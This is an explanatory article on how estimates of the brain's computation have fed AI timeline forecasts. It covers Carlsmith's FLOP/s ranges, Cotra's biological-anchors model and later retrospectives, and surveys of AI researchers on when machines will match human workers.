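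A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. A very simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s. A more realistic model by Eugene Izhikevich takes about 13,000, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. For 100 billion neurons, the three models take roughly $10^{13}$, $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

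This is the same range as before, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith says the low and high values were "neither principled nor fully independent". Many earlier estimates also multiply synapses by spikes, so they would all be wrong if that approach were wrong.

The estimate depends particularly heavily on whether synapses count as computing while no spike is arriving. The formula assumes they don't, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, typically a thousand times a second. Even at one FLOP per update, that takes $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which raises the low estimate 10,000-fold without any new discovery about the brain. The figure of $10^{18}$ that Smirnova and colleagues used in their comparison with the Frontier supercomputer is at the top of this range.

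### Scaling up from the retina

Another method starts with a part of the brain or nervous system whose job a program can already do, then scales up the program's cost. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that processes an image before sending it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry its output. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, and that the retina does this ten times a second. Experience with robot vision suggested that each detection takes a program about 100 calculations:

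$$10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 100 \text{ calculations} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ calculations per second}$$

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at $10^{14}$ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adjusts to changes in light. Carlsmith estimated that two more recent neural networks, which predict the spikes of retinal cells, would need $10^{13}$ and $10^{14}$ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Part of the gap may arise because Moravec estimated the computation for a program that finds edges and movement, while the networks are meant to reproduce what each cell does.

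The scaling factor is uncertain too. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the factor, Moravec's method gives estimates from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$, and estimates based on the newer networks range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because it probably learns less and its signals flow mostly in one direction.

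The brain's computation can also be estimated from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, which labels photographs about as accurately as people on one standard test, would need about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them. To scale this up to the whole brain, a forecaster has to decide how much of the brain does the same work. Carlsmith's report compares this to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He tried several assumptions, which he described as "very made-up", and got estimates from $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

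### Limits from energy and communication

Physics may provide an upper limit. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20 \text{ J/s}}{3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ J per bit}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

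An ordinary arithmetic operation turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a computer running at the brain's power and temperature could perform at most about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

However, the limit isn't strict for a brain. In principle, a system can compute without erasing information, by keeping enough of it to run every step backwards. Landauer's principle would then allow far more computation for the same energy. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought the brain doesn't come close to this. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so the true requirement is probably well below $10^{21}$.

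The research group AI Impacts started from communication instead. Its measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network that a system can follow each second. Carlsmith reports its estimate for the brain as $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS. A small sample of computers managed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, so if the brain had the same balance, then

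$$\text{brain FLOP/s} \approx \text{brain TEPS} \times \frac{10^{12}}{1.7 \times 10^9}$$

This gives between $10^{16}$ and a few times $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that brains and machines share the same balance. Engineers chose that balance for their machines, and there is no reason evolution would have produced the same one in brains.

Carlsmith gave most weight to counting spikes and judged $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s a plausible range. He considers it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. These are his own judgments, formed after conversations with more than 30 experts, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. The Frontier supercomputer runs at about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which is ten times the top of the plausible range and a thousandth of $10^{21}$.

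### Is one neuron a deep network?

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from an attempt to imitate a single cell. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron, not a living cell. They fed the simulated neuron random inputs and recorded its voltage and spikes.

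Imitating the cell accurately took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes to the millisecond. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage. When the team removed the NMDA effects from the model of the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

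ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre in Jerusalem, puts the result at 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for each cortical neuron. That makes the cost sound about a thousand times higher than for one simple unit, but the arithmetic is much heavier. By Carlsmith's estimate, the network needs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity:

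$$10^7 \times 2 \text{ FLOP} \times 1{,}000 \text{ per second} = 2 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s per neuron}$$

For 100 billion neurons, the total is $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, or two million times the $10^{15}$ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

This total may overestimate even the computation needed to imitate the brain. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might do as well, and the brain may not need every spike to arrive at exactly the right millisecond. Carlsmith was also wary of relying on a single result that was unpublished at the time. A journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), has since appeared.

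The more important objection is that copying a neuron's detailed behaviour is different from doing its job. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though people may need a supercomputer to predict one. In locusts, one neuron helps the insect avoid collisions, and researchers think its complicated electrical behaviour carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do those calculations without simulating the cell.

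Someone who didn't understand chips might make the same mistake with Nvidia's V100, a 2017 graphics chip with about $2 \times 10^{10}$ transistors and a clock that ticks about $10^9$ times a second. If they allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would conclude that matching the chip takes $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. Its actual speed is about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

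The shape of a neuron is another reason to expect a smaller number. Its inputs arrive on branches, which can process signals before passing them on. Suppose a simple model adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises to only 1,120. However, a model that recalculates every branch each millisecond could need hundreds of times more computation than one that recalculates branches only when spikes arrive.

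A program might also need less computation at larger scales if it can treat many neurons as a group, since the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing their idea by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that the seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more computation than the simple formulas allow. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out how much of a neuron's computational capacity the brain uses. Until someone shows that the brain uses most of it, the study is a good reason to take very high estimates seriously, but not to adopt one as the best guess.

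### What a chip's rating leaves out

The estimates could also make a computer look more capable than it is. A chip reaches its advertised peak speed only when data reaches its arithmetic units in time. If memory is too small or too slow, those units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and other resources, and warns that a FLOP/s estimate therefore can't show which actual machines could match a brain.

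Memory requirements alone can greatly change estimates of how many chips a brain simulation needs. Ten V100s have a combined peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, but storing one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses would take 100 terabytes. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take more than 3,000 chips. Izhikevich ran into this problem with a simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. They could not be stored, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

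The way chips do arithmetic also affects how much useful computation they perform. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the dense grids of numbers that AI chips multiply with the brain, where each neuron connects to relatively few others and most are silent at any moment. An ordinary chip running such a sparse network spends much of its time multiplying by zero, which counts towards its FLOP/s but contributes nothing to the result. A computer rated at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s might therefore be much too slow for a program that needs $10^{15}$ useful FLOP/s.

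These problems depend on the program and the hardware, and engineers can reduce them with faster memory or chips that skip the zeros. A program that matched the brain might not need to store every synapse.

### Would a separate unit for brains help?

Chiel and colleagues suggest that nobody may know exactly how efficient the brain is until researchers define a biological equivalent of the FLOP. Stiefel and Coggan had already named this unit the "BioFlop" in the 2023 paper in which they predicted an energy barrier to superintelligence. Chiel and colleagues argue that artificial neurons leave out much, including the cell's shape, short-term changes in its synapses and differences between neurons. They add that the basic unit of computation might be smaller than a neuron, such as a synapse or an ion channel. They accept that a BioFlop could be hard to define because the brain's signals vary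 continuously.

A unit like this could help biologists compare one brain with another, but forecasters would still have to convert it to FLOP to compare a brain with a computer. Suppose one BioFlop meant one spike arriving at one synapse. By Carlsmith's figures, a human brain would then perform $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ BioFlops a second. Replacing one BioFlop could take 1 FLOP, 100 or many more, so the brain's equivalent in FLOP would still be uncertain.

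### Enough hardware, but no program

An estimate of the brain's computation provides a rough check on whether a computer is big enough to do a brain's work. Most of these methods suggest that a machine that performs $10^{18}$ useful FLOP/s, with memory to match, is fast enough. The check is less informative about slower machines, because the estimates describe speeds that would probably be enough, and a slower machine might still succeed with a more efficient program. The plausible range alone covers a factor of 10,000, so forecasters should also distrust any argument that depends on the difference between, say, $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$.

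We can't tell from an estimate of the brain's computation alone how hard it is to find the right program. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, performed about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had software that would make it do everything a brain can.

In machine learning, developers find the program by training it, which takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. Training means running the network again and again, so a network that takes more computation to run usually takes more to train. But to estimate the computation for training from the computation for one run, a forecaster has to know how many runs training requires, and a count of synapses and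 spikes doesn't provide that.

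## What happened to forecasts built on the brain's computation?

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The most influential of these forecasts, published in 2020, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which now looks about 20 years too late. The main reason is that effective compute grew several times faster than the forecast assumed. This mattered more than any plausible error in estimating the brain's computation from its synapses and spikes.

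### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{14}$ calculations per second. He predicted that a supercomputer would match it before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The hardware came early. Supercomputers passed his figure in 2005, and graphics cards under $1,000 can now exceed it in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. But no supercomputer of 2005 could do a person's work, because no suitable program existed.

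Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used a higher figure of $10^{16}$ and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2020. Graphics cards near that price in 2020 were tens or hundreds of times slower, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That date hasn't arrived, but it looks far more reasonable now than it did in 2005, even though his hardware forecast was too optimistic.

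Both forecasters estimated the computation needed to run a mind, and left open how much it would take to find the right program.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to fill that gap by estimating training compute. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy. Its main estimates combine four quantities:

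1. **Computation while running ($F$).** Cotra starts with $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain, the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and multiplies it by ten in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. The model therefore needs $10^{16}$ FLOP for each "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed.
2. **Number of weights ($P$).** Judging by existing networks, a model that performs $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
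3. **Number of data points ($KP^{\alpha}$).** Larger networks need more training data. Cotra takes $\alpha$ to be about 0.8, so ten times as many weights need about six times as many data points.
4. **Effective horizon ($H$).** This is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs to get one data point's worth of feedback.

Multiplying them gives

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$$

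A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback on each prediction almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. For a model that learns to run a company, feedback on whether a decision was good might take years. Cotra calls the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

There are good arguments for both ends of that range. A network that learns to predict what comes next may pick up concepts that carry over to long tasks with little extra training. But people can learn a complicated new skill over months, and evolution may have needed feedback from whole lifetimes to produce that ability. If so, developers may need to train models on very long episodes too.

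Cotra illustrates the problem with a simple model in which a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody knew whether $q$ was closer to 0.8, which gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, or to 0.2, which gives 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into short, medium and long, and added three anchors that use other biological quantities. Each anchor has a wide probability distribution. The table gives the medians for 2020 algorithms.

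| Anchor | What it uses | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per data point | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, about 9 hours per data point | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
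| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, about a year per data point | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution's computation | – | 10% |

For the medium horizon, the formula works out roughly as

$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^{4} \text{ s}) \times 10^{14} \text{ data points} \approx 3 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

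The lifetime anchor starts from a much lower figure than the table shows. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because machines were already learning from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes.

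Cotra then ruled out anything below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything below $10^{27}$. If so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. These changes raised the lifetime median to $10^{28}$.

The evolution anchor multiplies the time since neurons first appeared by the computation of all the animals alive at any moment:

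$$10^{16} \text{ s} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s each} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra had spent the least time on this anchor and expected that developers could improve on evolution, which used noisy signals and far larger populations than necessary.

The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ weights, one for each byte in the human genome, but has to train them over horizons of years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. It seemed more useful as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

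### When could anyone afford it?

A threshold gives a date only when combined with a forecast of what developers can afford. The model's best guesses for the three sources of growth were:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years, slowing as it approached 1% of the largest economy's output.
- **Hardware.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
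- **Algorithms.** The compute needed to reach a given anchor would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a total saving of between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the anchor.

Together, the rates after 2025 multiply effective compute by 2.3 to 2.6 each year. *Biological Anchors* gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

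These dates were early for formal models. In a later comparison by Epoch AI, the four other models had medians from 2064 to beyond 3000. Forecasts that relied on judgment had medians of 2039 on the forecasting site Metaculus, 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 2059 in a survey by AI Impacts.

Experienced forecasters would not have corrected the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's figures would have moved the model's median forecast from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because participants expected spending to grow slowly. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, more than the participants' median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024.

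### How an error moves the date

If the largest training run uses $C$ of effective compute today and this grows $g$-fold each year, it reaches a threshold $T$ after

$$\frac{\log (T/C)}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

Multiplying the threshold by $k$ adds $\log k$ to the numerator, so an error by a factor of $k$ moves the date by $\log k / \log g$ years, however far away the threshold was.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a millionfold error |
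|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 2.8 years | 16.6 years |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 10.8 years |
| 10.7 times | 1.0 year | 5.8 years |

An error in the growth rate, by contrast, scales the whole wait, because the wait is inversely proportional to $\log g$. If the true $\log g is twice the assumed value, a 10-year wait becomes 5 years and a 40-year wait becomes 20. The error therefore changes the forecast by more years when the threshold is further away, and most of Cotra's thresholds were very far away.

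### Growth turned out much faster

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) found that this was where the forecast went wrong. The retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with measurements by Epoch AI. Computation for the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year and algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

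Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, were fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, which also increased the total computation used. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress, where they expected gains of about 30% a year and the actual gains were about 200%.

Cotra took the figure for algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on how hard the task is. Hernandez and Brown had measured progress towards matching an early program, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. Cotra had admitted to having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

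The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found is a gain of 68% a year, more than twice the figure in Cotra's model. Cotra chose a lower figure because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative task that nobody had achieved. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and relying on image recognition accounts for the rest.

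Alexander's figure for the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected also needs correcting. The retrospective puts it at 3.6 times a year, the same as its figure for the measured growth in computation alone. Crox's own figure for Davidson's original model is about 2.5. Cotra may have expected growth close to 3.6 times a year up to 2025, when spending was supposed to jump, but not over the whole forecast. Starting from the roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP used for GPT-3 in 2020, growth at that rate would reach the medium-horizon median in 2041, but the model's actual median date is 2052, which requires growth of 2.3 times a year. The forecast was therefore further from the measured growth than the retrospective suggests.

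The next table applies the slow and the fast rate to every anchor, again starting from GPT-3.

| Anchor | Median reached at 2.3 times a year | Median reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2034 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2049 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2052 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2061 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate alone moves the medium-horizon date from 2052 to 2031. To get the same result by correcting the threshold alone, Cotra would have had to lower it by a factor of nearly 30 million.

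No reasonable correction to the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could have moved the date that far. An error in the estimate counts almost twice, because a larger model also needs more data, but the estimate would still have had to be about 14,000 times too high. That would put the brain's true figure near $7 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, well below $10^{13}$, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range.

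The threshold as a whole also depends on the horizon. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 19 years at the slow rate and 7 at the fast one. Alexander argues that the differences between the horizon anchors are small compared with the 12 orders of magnitude that the model covers, but they had little effect on Cotra's median only because the high and low anchors roughly balanced.

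Crox's calculation changed more than the growth rate, although Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030. In Crox's account, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the threshold from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, assuming that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for other scenarios.

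In Davidson's model, the threshold mattered at least as much as the growth rate. Crox corrected the threshold by looking at what AI systems could already do, without making a new estimate of the brain's computation.

### Was the method wrong, or only its inputs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from the amount the other uses. He also expected new methods that could not be represented by a steady rate of algorithmic progress, and thought AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's model implied.

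Alexander's earlier post retells one of the essay's arguments, which applies the model to the past. If algorithms had become 50 times more efficient since some date before deep learning, researchers with the old methods and 50 times as much computation should be able to reproduce any result from 2021. That seems absurd, because the old methods could not have produced some of those results at any realistic scale. Defenders could answer that the model covers only ordinary improvements, not paradigm changes, but then it can't be used to forecast progress in years when the paradigm changes.

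In 2026 Alexander judged that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky described had not happened. Models that reason at length before answering had brought faster progress from about 2024, but developers were still mostly scaling up the same kind of network. Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates still holds up well, because it didn't require a new paradigm. Either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would look for something better, and either outcome would bring the date forward.

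The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model, despite its many parts, could depend almost entirely on one of them, and suspected that this part was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If the price keeps falling for long enough, somebody will be able to afford enough computation to meet any threshold, including the one based on evolution. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong input but was right about the danger of depending on one. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers.

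The model's design helped to hide this weakness. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution for the compute threshold is extremely wide, from about $10^{24}$ to $10^{50}$ FLOP. But the model used single best guesses for spending, prices and algorithms, so doubts about them never widened the range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar criticism and correctly predicted faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data.

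That choice affects the forecast date for the medium-horizon threshold. If yearly growth could be anything from 2.3 to 10.7 times, the date could be anywhere from 2031 to 2052, even without any uncertainty about the brain. Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet for trying other values, but the published probabilities for a date as early as 2030 were low.

### Do the anchors only set bounds?

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* while accepting most of the criticisms. He agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by brute trial and error in one enormous training run, and that computation was unlikely to be the only obstacle, since developers also need data, researchers and suitable training tasks. But he argued that the model could still show which dates would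 be surprising.

Under the model, developers would be able to afford about as much training by 2060 as anyone had plausibly argued they would need, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two in three chance by 2100. He put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

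The argument works better for late dates than for early ones. If computation will be plentiful by 2060, a forecaster who expects no transformative AI by then has to name some other obstacle, and faster growth strengthens that point. But Karnofsky limited the probability of early dates partly because he expected a shortage of computation. It was hard to imagine developers having enough by 2036 if long horizons mattered. If computation grew by a factor of 10.7 each year, they would reach even the median requirement for long horizons in 2035, so anyone who still puts the probability by 2036 below 50% needs other reasons.

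Cotra soon revised the original dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. Two of these reasons concern the target or the threshold. Cotra therefore corrected a different part of the forecast from the one the 2026 retrospective blames, but the median still moved 12 years earlier.

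Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the growth of effective compute, which produces better AI. Davidson estimated that going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Without any help from AI, that increase would take 10 years if effective compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or just under 4 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7.

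According to Alexander, the feedback loop brought the median forward by about 10 years, to 2043. That still looks late, but the loop can't explain why progress outran both forecasts in the period the retrospective covers, because it had hardly begun to operate then. If AI does speed up research, $g$ will keep rising, and errors in the threshold will shift the forecast by even fewer years than the formula gives for a constant rate.

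### Has anyone tested the anchors?

Only the lowest anchor, a brain's computation over 32 years, has had anything like a test. It comes to about $10^{24}$ FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its training used about 100 lifetimes' worth of computation, without anything like the rise from 3% to 30% annual economic growth that Cotra associates with transformative AI. If Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is right, one lifetime of computation was not enough to produce transformative AI with the methods available.

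Cotra's adjusted median of $10^{28}$ FLOP is harder to judge, because it assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Grok-3's $10^{26}$ FLOP was equivalent to $3^5$ times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or about $2.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which is above the median. If the compute needed halved only every 3.5 years, as the model assumed for this anchor, it was equivalent to less than $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is far below the median. Nobody is going to test the figure directly by training a 2020-style model on $10^{28}$ FLOP. Even passing the median wouldn't refute the anchor, since half of its probability lies higher.

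Cotra also made a smaller estimate that is easier to check. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person. If the size of the genome determined the number of weights, a model that could learn new video games as well as people do should have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Nobody had built one, which Cotra took as evidence against the genome anchor. An ordinary network a tenth the size of a mouse brain would have cost about $200 million to train, enough for roughly $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the same price per FLOP.

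Leading models had probably passed that amount well before March 2026, when the best still scored 0.5% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline six months later. The estimate therefore looks somewhat low, although Cotra meant a model trained specifically to learn games, and these models learned mostly from text.

METR's results give some indirect evidence about Cotra's horizons, but METR and Cotra use the word differently. METR's horizon is the length of task that a trained model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor. His reason is that models have long been able to do tasks that take people seconds, and AI has not yet transformed the world.

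The short-horizon anchor assumes that skills learned from quick feedback will carry over to long tasks. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next token, and the best ones now complete tasks that take people days. This supports the anchor but doesn't prove it, because developers also train recent models on longer tasks with reinforcement learning.

The higher anchors will remain untested for some years. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply could support a training run of up to $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, and chip production could support one of about $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Without better algorithms, neither run would reach even the short-horizon median of $10^{31}$ FLOP. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, the smaller run would be worth about $5 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP by 2020 standards. That would exceed the medium-horizon median but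 still be about 2,000 times too small for the long horizon.

If growth continues at 10.7 times a year, the date transformative AI arrives will be only weak evidence of which anchor was right, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are only seven years apart. Limits on power, chips or money could slow growth after 2030, and the choice of anchor would then matter much more. The 2,000-fold gap between that 2030 training run and the long-horizon median would take nine years to close at 2.3 times a year, compared with about three at the recent rate.

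## Do forecasts change with the way the human milestone is described?

Cotra's forecast depended on a calculated threshold. Many forecasters instead ask experts or the public when machines will be able to do what people do. The answers depend heavily on how the question describes that milestone. In one survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years earlier than the date for machines outperforming them in every occupation.

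### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 15% of the people reached took part.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation is automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

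The team gave most questions to a random subset of participants, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain a large gap. The question about tasks received 1,714 usable answers and the one about occupations received 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Two earlier surveys had used nearly the same questions.

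| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, had already noted that the forecast date for full automation of occupations was much later than the date for tasks. Even the direction of change between 2016 and 2022 depended on the wording. The date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so part of that movement may be chance.

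The order of the dates is odder than the size of the gap. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do all the tasks that make up any job. Occupations should therefore become automatable no later than tasks do:

$$T_{\text{occupations}} \le T_{\text{tasks}}$$

The researchers gave occupations the latest date in all three surveys. They also gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by about 2050, three years after the date they gave for AI doing every task.

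### Why did the answers differ?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when they were asked about tasks, so some may have allowed for a war or another catastrophe when they answered about occupations. Some may have thought of occupations as involving physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

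The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they already had a particularly hard case in mind. The team could test this by putting the same exercise before the question about tasks.

The jobs people named are some evidence against the explanation based on physical work. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical jobs, most of which are done at a desk. The sciences followed with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

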